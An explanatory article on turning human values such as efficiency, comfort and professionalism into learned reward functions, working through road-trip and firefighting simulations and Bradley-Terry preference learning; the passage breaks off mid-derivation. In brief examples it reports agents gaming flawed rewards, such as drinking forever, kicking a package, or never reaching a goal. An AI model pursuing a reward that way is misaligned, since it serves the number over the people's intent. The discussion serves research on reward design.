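# Learning reward functions from human-meaningful value specifications

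## What does it mean to express a human value as a reward function?

Learning reward functions from value specifications is an area of artificial intelligence research that aims to turn words for human concerns, such as safety, comfort or professionalism, into numbers from which a machine can learn how to act. A *value* here is a named human concern that guides choices. A passenger who asks for a comfortable ride expects the driver to know roughly what to do, but a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, needs something more explicit. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*, and over time it changes its behaviour to collect as much total reward as possible. The *reward function* is the rule that sets these numbers. Expressing a value as a reward function therefore means specifying how well each available action serves that value in every situation.

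### A road trip as a decision problem

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a car journey as its running example. The driver wants to get from one point in a road network to another. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the stretch of road the car is on. The *action* is what the agent does next, here turning into one of the roads that leave the junction ahead. A *state-action pair* is a state together with an action in that state.

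Even a modest road network has many state-action pairs. The part of the Shanghai network on which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method has 714 road segments, and so 714 states, each with its own available actions. The learner therefore works from *features*, the observable properties of a pair, written φ(s, a) for action a in state s. In the running example, the features of a road segment are its average travel time and the average fuel consumption of the cars that use it. The choice of features limits what a reward function can distinguish. If two roads have the same travel time and fuel consumption, every reward function over those two features assigns them the same reward, even if one of them runs past a school.

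A *trajectory*, usually written τ, is the sequence of state-action pairs that makes up a whole trip, from first road to last. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It gives either one fixed action for each state or a probability for each possible action. On the road map, each action has one certain outcome: a car that turns left ends up on the left-hand road. In other settings, an action can lead to any of several states, each with some probability, so one policy can produce many trajectories. The agent's task is to find the policy whose trajectories have the highest total reward on average. Many researchers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, as Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) do in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. At a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The sums below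 have no discount.

An agent that maximizes total reward will accept low rewards now if they lead to large enough rewards later. It will also choose many small rewards over one large one if the small ones add up to more.

### From a value word to a score

Suppose that two values matter on the trip, efficiency and sustainability. At the outset each word is only a label. It acquires a meaning through a *value reward*, a reward function for that one value:

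R_v(φ(s, a)) = how well action a in state s serves value v

For efficiency, the value reward of a road segment could be the negative of its travel time. For sustainability, it could be the negative of its fuel consumption. A reward closer to zero is better because it means less time or fuel. Few values can be measured this directly. In a firefighting simulation by the same authors, a table of rules sets the value rewards according to the circumstances.

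Adding up the value reward over a trip gives the trip's score on that value:

A_v(τ) = R_v(φ(s₀, a₀)) + R_v(φ(s₁, a₁)) + … + R_v(φ(sₙ, aₙ))

The full set of value rewards, one for each word on the list, is the *grounding*. Mathematically it is a vector. For any trip it yields one score per value, with no verdict yet on which trip is best overall, because that depends on who is travelling. Each person has *value weights*, numbers that say how much each value counts for that person, and the person's own reward is a weighted sum:

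R_person(s, a) = w₁R₁(φ(s, a)) + w₂R₂(φ(s, a)) + …

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply this to a choice between two routes. One is short but goes through a congested city centre. The other follows the highway, takes slightly longer and burns much less fuel. The traveller values efficiency twice as much as sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
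| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The city total is 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6, and the highway total is 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4. The highway scores higher even though efficiency has the larger weight and favours the city. The highway loses 0.3 on efficiency, which the weight doubles to 0.6, but it gains 0.8 on sustainability. A weight therefore works as an exchange rate between values. The city route would score higher only if efficiency counted more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as much as sustainability. At weights of 3 and 1, for instance, the totals are −7.4 for the city and −7.5 for the highway.

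The authors warn that such totals depend on the units of measurement. In their example, if time is measured in units half as long, every efficiency score doubles, to −3.6 for the city and −4.2 for the highway. Efficiency on its own still ranks the routes in the same order, but weights of 2 and 1 now give −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway, so the city wins. "Twice as important" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes a scale for each value, and a learner must recover the sizes of the differences between trips under each value as well as their order. In the Shanghai experiment, the authors brought the values onto similar scales by dividing each feature by its total on the costliest path.

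By contrast, multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change any ranking. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to make each person's weights sum to 1. The traveller's weights become 2/3 and 1/3, the totals shrink to about −1.87 and −1.80, and the highway still ranks higher.

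### What a value means and how much it counts

The chain from word to choice has two unknowns, and the 2026 work on single agents treats them as separate learning tasks. The first task is to learn the grounding, which is what each value means in the setting. People who know the setting compare pairs of trips on one value at a time, judging, for example, which trip was more sustainable and by how much. The Bradley-Terry model relates these answers to scores. The second task is to learn the weights, which are how much each value counts for a particular person, from the trips that person chose. Either task can be done alone. For example, a learner could infer the weights from behaviour if a questionnaire had already supplied the grounding.

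The argument for the split is that people tend to agree more on what values mean than on how to prioritise them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues cite medicine as a field with a near-consensus on what its values mean, and the World Values Survey as evidence that value-based opinions differ widely between countries. A shared grounding also makes it possible to compare people's priorities. If two travellers accept the same scores for the two routes and still choose differently, they weight the values differently. If each had a private notion of sustainability, an observer could not tell whether their choices differed because of their priorities or because of what the word meant to them.

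People do not always share one meaning of a value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work, and they accept that there may be no single grounding that represents everyone in a multicultural society. They also take the list of values as given, so someone has to decide beforehand that efficiency and sustainability matter on this trip and that safety, for example, does not.

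### Three assumptions

To turn trips into numbers this way, the authors assume that scores add up over steps, values combine linearly, and people choose according to their values.

Adding up scores is a special case of the reward hypothesis, the idea in reinforcement learning that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that this holds exactly when a person's preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth condition on how preferences behave when an extra step is added at the start. One of the classical axioms, completeness, requires that for any two outcomes the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that happiness and justice may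 not be comparable. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, showed that the classical axioms alone guarantee only a number for each whole trajectory. Breaking that number into a simple sum of rewards, one per step, requires a further condition, which they call additivity.

Ten minutes in a queue may barely matter to a driver who is early but be disastrous for one who is already late. If the state records only the road segment, a reward per segment can't capture this difference, because the same queue would need two different rewards. The designer can fix this by adding lateness to the state, but then there are more states to learn about.

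Linear combination here means that a person's total is a weighted sum of the value scores, with no negative weights. A gain on one value can then always make up for a loss on another, as with the highway. This form cannot represent someone who refuses any trip above a certain fuel limit, however fast. It also cannot represent someone who wants to harm a value, because the lowest weight is zero, which means indifference. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend linear rewards as easy to interpret and compute with, and note that the features can capture nonlinear effects. Objections to linear weighting are better discussed with the methods that infer the weights.

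Together, these two assumptions allow an agent to receive the traveller's reward one road at a time, which is the form that reinforcement learning algorithms require. Suppose the city route consists of three segments with efficiency rewards of −0.5, −0.9 and −0.4 and sustainability rewards of −0.6, −1.0 and −0.4. The totals are −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, as in the example. With weights of 2 and 1, the traveller's rewards for the segments are −1.6, −2.8 and −1.2, which add up to −5.6, the same total as before. Weighting the rewards for each segment and then adding them gives the same result as adding first and then weighting.

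Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' remaining assumption is that an artificial agent can reproduce a person's choices by picking the trajectories that score best on that person's weighted values and using other considerations only to break ties. A driver who takes the city route to collect a child from school breaks this assumption, and a learner that considers only time and fuel would mistake the detour for a preference for efficiency. The researchers offer the weighted sum as a hypothesis about what people choose, not as a description of how they deliberate, and cite psychologists who hold that moral judgement is mostly fast and intuitive. They have yet to test the hypothesis in real-world settings. Their framework is also consequentialist, in that it scores actions by how far they promote a value and has no separate place for duties.

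### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

If time and fuel were the only concerns, a programmer could write the reward function quickly. Shi and Knox describe a designer who starts with an aim such as avoiding traffic, asks why it matters, concludes that the goal is to minimise time, and chooses trip duration in seconds as the measure. For passenger discomfort, they suggest measuring a passenger satisfaction score, so the designer still has to ask people.

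Experts also make mistakes with quantities that are easy to measure. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared two trips under nine published driving rewards. In one trip, the car drives well until it crashes halfway. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. The trip with the crash had the higher total reward under seven of the nine. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent must keep itself fed, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these participants, 53% wrote rewards that failed to encode the task, mainly because they rated how good each state was and forgot that rewards accumulate. One gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy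 under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever.

Tuning by hand is also slow. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Five worked without a measure of how closely their rewards matched an expert's preferences. They made 50 adjustments on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. Six others had the measure and averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time.

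People find it much easier to say which of two trips was better than to score either one, so learning methods use these comparisons. The *true reward* is the reward function that the learner tries to recover. Researchers can check the result against it in a simulation, where they wrote it themselves, but nobody can observe it directly in a person. The *reward model* is the trained model, usually a neural network, that approximates the true reward.

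Instead of learning a reward function, researchers can have a language model write it as code. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) favour this approach in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that learned reward models take a lot of compute to run in large simulations and are hard to correct. In their experiments, robots completed tasks more successfully with rewards written by language models than with rewards written by people, but the generated rewards did not always capture what people meant. When the task was to push a package gently to a target, a simulated humanoid kicked or threw it under both a human-written reward and one from Eureka, an earlier system that uses language models to write rewards. Their own system corrected this by giving videos of the behaviour to a model, which then revised the code.

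## How is a value word given numbers in a particular setting?

In the road trip example, the two value words, efficiency and sustainability, were given. In practice, people have to choose the words, agree on what they mean in the setting, and link that meaning to features an agent can observe.

### Where the list of values comes from

Psychologists have proposed general lists of values and moral concerns. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values has ten values, among them security, achievement, benevolence and tradition. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed, groups moral concerns under headings such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Both theories are meant to describe people in general, so a designer who starts from "security" still has to work out what it means in a particular setting, such as a road junction.

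The alternative is to ask the people concerned. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite value sensitive design, an approach to designing technology in which the stakeholders of each field name the values at issue. Other researchers look for values in texts or run experiments to find out what people prefer.

Even within one profession, organisations stress different values. *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) reports that many fire services in Ecuador stress self-sacrifice, whereas the Catalan Fire Brigade makes the safety of its own firefighters a core value. The researchers consulted members of the Catalan brigade and chose two values that often conflict in the brigade's work. *Professionalism* means following the organisation's rules and procedures, which include keeping firefighters safe. *Proximity*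 is sensitivity to what an incident means for the local community, and it can justify a fast and risky rescue.

To turn such a definition into a number, Osman and colleagues first look for behaviour that an observer could record, then write a rule that scores each behaviour. For teamwork, they suggest recording whether a team member relays critical information by radio within a set time, or covers a teammate who enters a room. The scores leave out some of the meaning. They note that professionalism can also include composure, good communication and continuous learning, but their simulation has no feature for any of these, so none of them can affect the score.

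### Roads: one feature for each value

In the Shanghai road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each of three values a single feature. Fuel represents sustainability and time represents efficiency, as in the running example, and the negative of a "comfort cost" represents comfort. Each type of road has a fixed rate for each of the three, which they multiply by the length of the segment instead of measuring individual roads.

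| Road type | Fuel | Comfort cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 12 | 30 | 14.29 |
| Secondary | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| Tertiary | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Unclassified | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Residential | 20 | 1 | 66.67 |
| Living street | 25 | 1 | 66.67 |

Compared with a residential street of the same length, a primary road takes about a fifth of the time and 60% of the fuel, but is assigned 30 times the discomfort. The primary road is therefore better here for efficiency and sustainability, but worse for comfort.

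Time and fuel have physical units, but comfort does not, and the authors stipulate its cost. They say they set it higher on faster roads, though a passenger who dislikes the constant braking of residential streets would set it higher on slower ones. The rates also do not fully follow the stated rule. Unclassified roads, a map category for minor public roads, are the second fastest type in the table but share the lowest comfort cost.

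This kind of specification is easy to inspect, because anyone who disputes the meaning of comfort can point to one column. It is also easy to learn, because each value reward is proportional to one input.

### Fires: rules that depend on the situation

No single measurement captures professionalism, because whether it is professional to enter a building depends on the fire, the equipment and what the firefighter knows. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir therefore wrote a set of rules for a simulated building fire. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted it to test their learning method.

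Five features describe the state: fire intensity (five levels, from none to severe), the number of people inside (zero to four), whether the equipment is ready, whether knowledge of the building and the fire is good or poor, and the firefighter's health (four levels). That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. With five actions there are 2,000 state-action pairs, and each pair needs a score between −1 and 1 for each value. These figures come from the published version of the learning paper. An earlier manuscript has 1,200 states and seven actions, two of which move the firefighter between floors.

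The neural network that learns the scores receives the features in one-hot form, with a separate yes-or-no input for each possible level of a feature. This avoids representing a severe fire as a fixed multiple of a low one. The state takes up 18 inputs, not counting those for the action.

A handful of rules fill in all the scores:

| Action | When it applies | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
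| Evacuate occupants | People inside | 1 − 0.2 × intensity − 0.1 × knowledge | 1.0 |
| Contain fire | Fire burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire burning, equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire burning, equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | Knowledge poor | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Any pointless action | For example, evacuating an empty building | −1.0 | −1.0 |
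| Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated | Always | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Knowledge counts as 0 when it is poor and 1 when it is good.

The example is a fire of intensity 3, with people inside, equipment ready, poor knowledge and an unhurt firefighter. Evacuating scores 1 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.4 for professionalism and 1.0 for proximity. The last three columns show the weighted total for three different weights on professionalism, with the rest of the weight on proximity.

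| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Contain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Suppress aggressively | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Update knowledge | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Prepare equipment | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If w is the weight on professionalism, evacuating totals 1 − 0.6w and containing totals 0.2 + 0.6w. On this step alone, containing beats evacuating when w is above 2/3, and updating knowledge beats both when w is above 7/9, or about 0.78. Aggressive suppression is never the best choice. It would also injure the firefighter in this state, because knowledge is poor, but injuries do not affect the score until the firefighter is incapacitated.

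An agent that adds up rewards over many steps can choose differently. Suppose four people are inside, and the agent has time both to evacuate them all and to put out the fire by containing it three times. If it evacuates first, its professionalism total is 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.0. If it contains first, the fire is out when it evacuates, so each evacuation scores 1.0 and the total is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.0 = 6.4. The proximity total is 4.6 either way. An agent that gives professionalism any weight would therefore do better to put out the fire first, even though evacuating scores higher on a single step whenever that weight is below two thirds.

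In a real fire, people may die while they wait, but under the simulation's printed rules, no action or delay makes the fire grow and nobody inside comes to harm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add some urgency by discounting rewards by a factor of 0.7 per step, and in their version the policy with the highest proximity score starts by evacuating. An agent's behavior under a value reward therefore depends on how the simulated world works as well as on the scores.

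### A slip in the printed formula

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that evacuating may be less professional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building, but their evacuation formula gives a lower score when the firefighter knows the building well. Their tables code good knowledge as 1, so the term "− 0.1 × knowledge" subtracts 0.1. At intensity 3, evacuating scores 0.4 with poor knowledge and 0.3 with good knowledge.

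The original paper contains the same slip. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explain that professionalism should fall as visibility gets worse, but their formula has the same two terms, except that it stops the score from going below zero. In their worked example, a firefighter who evacuates people after the fire is out and with good visibility receives 0.9. The score would be 1.0 if the formula subtracted points for poor visibility. Osman and colleagues, who describe the scores in words, do give the full +1 for evacuating with no fire and good knowledge, and 0 for a severe fire and poor knowledge.

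All three papers therefore agree on the intention, but the two printed formulas contradict it. A formula that fits the intention is 1 − 0.2 × intensity − 0.1 × (1 − knowledge). With it, evacuating in the worked state scores 0.3 for professionalism instead of 0.4, and containing overtakes evacuating at a weight of about 0.62 instead of 0.67. Both teams have published their code. The sign in the code determines which rule their experiments used, and it could differ from the printed one.

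Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give containing a fire only with adequate equipment as an example of professionalism, but containing a fire scores 0.8 in their table whatever the state of the equipment. It is unclear how they number the intensity levels. The original paper's rule for injuries starts at "moderate" fire, while theirs starts at intensity 3, which is "high" if the five levels run from 0 to 4.

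Researchers usually call a table like this the ground truth. The name does little harm when the table is used to test a learning algorithm, because the scores are about equally hard to recover with either sign. But accuracy in such a test measures agreement with the table, so a model that recovered the printed formula perfectly would have learned that ignorance makes an evacuation more professional. The difference is only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. It would still matter for the use Osman and colleagues intend, which is giving firefighters feedback on their choices, because a trainee who checked the floor plan before going in would lose points on every evacuation that followed.

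### Asking practitioners what a value means

Asking a firefighter whether it is more professional to evacuate people with a floor plan or without one could have caught the slip. Studies that put such questions to practitioners are still rare. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite a user-study design for healthcare that Manel Rodríguez-Soto and others published in 2025. It covers four principles of bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The aim is to use participants' answers to infer a function that scores how well an action serves each principle. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues regard this as a form of value learning from highly structured demonstrations.

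Osman and colleagues relied on specialists to formalise the values for firefighting because data on how firefighters act on them are scarce. They expect agreement to be hard to reach because stakeholders interpret abstract values differently, and a definition has to be specific enough to score but flexible enough for very different incidents. As one remedy, they suggest combining stakeholders' views using methods from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They have not yet tried the system in real training but plan to do so with the Catalan brigade.

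Consulting practitioners about which values matter does not by itself justify the individual scores. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explain that containing a fire scores 0.8 for professionalism because it is "highly aligned" with that value, and that aggressive suppression scores 0.6 because it is aligned, but less so. A firefighter can probably confirm that order, but it is much less clear how anyone would confirm that the gap is 0.2 and not 0.1 or 0.4. With a gap of 0.1, aggressive suppression would score 0.7 for professionalism and would become the best choice in the worked state for some weights.

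### Objections to scoring values

Some philosophers would object to giving values numbers at all, because moral life includes duties, and duties are not quantities to add up. Under the rules above, a firefighter who evacuates an empty building gets −1 for professionalism and can cancel it by updating poor knowledge for +1. If the first act were a breach of duty, such as abandoning a colleague, few people would accept that updating poor knowledge afterwards made up for it.

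Osman and colleagues write that their scores measure whether an action itself meets the organisation's expectations in its context, not its outcome. Containing a fire earns 0.8 for professionalism whether or not it saves anyone. A value reward can therefore reflect rules of conduct as well as consequences. But the agent still adds up the scores, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a violation.

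Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the simulated world can include the effects of breaking a norm. An action that violates one might lead to a punished state if someone detects it, and to a normal state otherwise. This gives the agent a reason to comply, but the agent then weighs the risk of punishment against the benefit of a violation, and will break the norm when the benefit is high or detection is unlikely.

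The framework of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can treat duties more strictly. In it, a norm marks an action in a given state as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Designers can remove the forbidden actions first and let the agent maximise value only over what remains, so that a high score can never justify a forbidden action. The researchers also score whole protocols, which are policies that an organisation prescribes. One example obliges the firefighter to assess the situation, then put out the fire, and only then evacuate. From their standard starting state, with a moderate fire and four people inside, it scores 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity. The protocol with the highest proximity scores 0.48 for professionalism and 0.74 for proximity. A brigade can see from these numbers how much proximity it gives up by following its rule, and still keep the rule. This seems the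 best reply to the objection from duty, although someone has to write the norms, since the value scores do not provide them.

Programs can also learn duties directly. In *prima facie* duty learning, a program infers general principles from examples of which action is preferable, with each action described by its ethical features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that these principles may not correspond to actual human values, and that the method assumes everyone has the same preferences about actions.

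Another objection, which the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is that a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome, can record how much a person values something but not why. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated to avoid the flu. An observer who infers rewards from her behaviour may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. The observer then cannot infer that she wants to be free of flu, or predict what else she would do to avoid it.

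He proposes to represent values as a network of causes and effects. The value of an outcome is then its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is what outcome o is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of another outcome x. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and no flu is worth 0, and vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 2 to 0.5, so being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her even if r(vaccinated) is zero. In that case, it would be worth nothing if she were already immune, because it wouldn't change her risk.

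In the firefighter table, preparing equipment scores 0.5 for professionalism, presumably because it makes later work safer. But the rule checks only whether the equipment is ready, so the firefighter gets the same 0.5 even when the fire is already out and the equipment no longer affects safety.

One reply is that learning a separate reward for each value keeps more structure than a single utility function does, since professionalism and proximity stay apart until someone weights them, but this does not restore the reasons within each value. De Font-Reaulx points to a stronger reply from reinforcement learning, which is that an agent with a model of its world can work out what is useful for what. Designers could reward only the things that people want for their own sake, such as rescued occupants and unhurt firefighters, and leave the agent to discover that preparing equipment helps. But the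 scores would then depend on outcomes again, and Osman and colleagues would lose the reply they can otherwise give to the objection from duty. A designer who wants to respect both objections has to decide, for each action, whether people value it in itself or for what it brings about.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that their representation is "flat". They suggest combining it with value taxonomies, which break a general value into more specific ones until each has a property that can be checked in the setting. They also consider letting the weights change with context, so that a driver who usually prefers efficiency could switch to sustainability in a densely populated area.

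## How is a value's reward learned from comparisons?

People can often say which of two rescues was more professional, and by how much, even if they could not write scoring rules like those in the firefighting simulation. A learner then has to find scores for single steps that fit those judgements about whole trajectories.

The statistical model for learning a reward from comparisons dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has an unseen score, and the difference between two scores sets the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used the model in deep reinforcement learning. They had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour and trained a neural network to predict the answers. Researchers still use this method. For example, *Reason-guided Human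 Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains the network to predict the reasons people give.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists comparisons, demonstrations and goals as the main kinds of feedback from which a reward can be learned. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose comparisons to learn what a value means, because someone who always picks the best of three options never reveals how the other two rank.

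### From two trips to one update

Suppose a learner is looking for the efficiency reward in the road trip example. It knows each route's time and fuel, which are 1.8 and 2.0 for the city and 2.1 and 1.2 for the highway. It does not know that efficiency depends on time alone. Its reward model, marked with a hat because it is an estimate, is

R̂ = −(a × time + b × fuel)

and it starts with a = b = 0.5. The right answer is a = 1 and b = 0.

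The model scores each road segment and adds up the scores along each route. With the starting weights, the city totals −1.90 and the highway −1.65, so the model wrongly ranks the highway as more efficient. The difference, d = R̂(city) − R̂(highway), is −0.25. The Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a probability that the city is the better of the two:

p = exp(R̂(city)) / [exp(R̂(city)) + exp(R̂(highway))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0.44

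For the same pair, an expert supplies a label y between 0 and 1. A label near 1 means that the city is much more efficient, a label near 0 means that the highway is, and 0.5 means that they are equal. Here the label is 0.574. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fits it:

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals y, and its slope with respect to d is p − y, here about −0.14. The negative slope means that d has to rise. Since d works out as 0.3a − 0.8b, the learner can raise it by increasing a or decreasing b. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on d. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are

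a = 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.54

b = 0.5 − 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.39

and p rises from 0.44 to 0.46. The learner repeats the step until p reaches the label. A neural network learns in the same way, except that it has many more weights and each update averages over a batch of pairs. For linear rewards like this one, the procedure is a standard statistical method, logistic regression on the differences in features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out.

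The update line in the 2026 paper's printed algorithm leaves out the minus sign of the loss, so implementing it as written would push the predictions away from the labels.

One comparison is not enough to determine two weights. From this pair alone, the learner would arrive at about a = 0.73 and b = −0.10, which reproduce the label exactly but make a trip count as more efficient the more fuel it burns.

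### Why the size of the difference matters

In the simulations, the labels come from the true scores. The city trip's efficiency score of −1.8 is 0.3 above the highway trip's −2.1, so the label is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) = 0.574. The label also gives back the difference in scores, since log(0.574 / 0.426) = 0.3. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat the label as a fixed measure of how much better one trip is. In Bradley and Terry's model, it is the chance that a judge who must pick one trip picks the city.

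Most work on learning from preferences uses bare answers of the form "the first is better", which amount to a label of 1. The true efficiency gap of 0.3 fits that label, but a gap of 0.5 fits it even better, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This changes the result for the traveller who weights efficiency at 2 and sustainability at 1. The highway leads by 0.8 on sustainability, so with the true gap the city's overall lead is 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the highway wins. With a learned gap of 0.5, the city's lead is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = +0.2, and the city wins. Both versions of the efficiency reward rank the two routes correctly on efficiency, so a test on that value alone would not reveal the error. Bare answers also leave no room for a tie. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of how people label their own emotions, describes this as a common problem in practice.

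Answers that only name the preferred option can still be used to estimate the size of the reward gap if people answer inconsistently, as the original model assumes. If 574 out of 1,000 answers favour the city, the gap is about 0.3. With only 100 answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2, too large to tell 0.3 from 0.5. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,600 answers on that single pair, although a model that shares weights across many pairs can pool their answers.

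Perfectly consistent answers are even less informative. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that if judges always choose the option with the higher total reward, even an unlimited number of their choices may not determine the best policy. In one of their examples, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action is equally likely to lose 10 or to win. If the win is worth 11, the risky action averages +0.5 and is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. The judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the answers are identical.

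Graded labels avoid this problem when the gaps are small, but for large gaps the labels cluster near 0 or 1. The last column below shows which gaps are consistent with a label that an expert has rounded to two decimals.

| True gap | Exact label | Gaps that round to the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.97 to 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.95 to 2.04 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 4.18 to 5.29 |
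| 7 | 0.999 | Anything above 5.29 |

Gaps this large arise easily in the firefighting simulation, where a trajectory has 50 steps. If one firefighter takes pointless actions in three steps where another contains the fire, the first scores 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 lower on professionalism.

Large gaps in reward slow down training, even though a computer stores enough decimals to tell probabilities of 0.993 and 0.999 apart. If the true gap is 0.3 and the model predicts 2.3, the correction p − y is 0.33. If the true gap is 5 and the model predicts 7, the error is still 2, but the correction is only 0.006, nearly 60 times smaller. Shorter trajectories would keep the gaps small, but it is unclear what people are judging when they see only part of a trip.

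### What graded labels can determine

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about learning from exact graded labels. According to Proposition 1, if training reaches the minimum loss, the learned total for every trajectory in the data equals the true total plus the same constant. This holds because, when p equals y, the learned gap between two trajectories equals the true gap, so the model is off by the same amount on both. If one of them is also compared with a third trajectory, the model is off by that amount on the third as well, and so on along the chain.

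The proposition requires a chain of comparisons that connects the trajectories. Suppose experts compare two city routes with each other and two mountain routes with each other, but never a city route with a mountain route. The learner could then add 10 to both mountain totals without contradicting any label. The researchers chose their training pairs so that such a chain connected them. The proposition also assumes that the network can represent the true reward, and it covers only trajectories in the data.

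Adding the same constant to every trajectory's total does not change how the trajectories rank. It can matter when an agent trains on the learned reward, because the constant may come from a shift in the reward for each step. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 points too high at every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot reveal this shift, because it adds the same amount to both totals. The shift would be harmless in the firefighting simulation, where every run lasts 50 steps. It would matter on the roads, where a trip ends at the destination. However, the road data can include trips of different lengths, and the road model has no constant term that could produce the shift.

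Suppose the learned total for each value is the true total multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that may differ between values. If all values share the same multiplier, then by Proposition 2 every weighted sum ranks the trajectories as it would with the true totals. The multiplier scales all differences equally, and the constants cancel when two trajectories are compared. If each value had its own multiplier, the ranking could change, just as changing the unit of time reversed the ranking of the two routes earlier.

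Proposition 1 guarantees a multiplier of 1 for every value when the graded labels are exact, but not when the reward is learned from people's yes-or-no answers, because the Bradley-Terry formula cannot distinguish a large difference in reward from consistent judging. As Knox and colleagues note, scaling the reward up has the same effect as reducing the noise in the answers. If people judge efficiency much more consistently than sustainability, perhaps because they can check it against a clock, the learned efficiency gaps will be too large relative to the sustainability gaps. If the learned efficiency gap were doubled to 0.6, the traveller's preference would switch to the city.

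### How few trajectories could be enough

Proposition 3, which has the strongest conclusion, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of k features and that the model has the same form. Comparisons among only k + 1 well-chosen trajectories then recover the reward exactly, with no leftover constant.

The road trip has two features, so three routes should do. Add a country road with a time of 2.4 and fuel of 1.5. The two efficiency gaps between the city and the other routes give two equations:

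0.3a − 0.8b = 0.3 (city and highway)

0.6a − 0.5b = 0.6 (city and country road)
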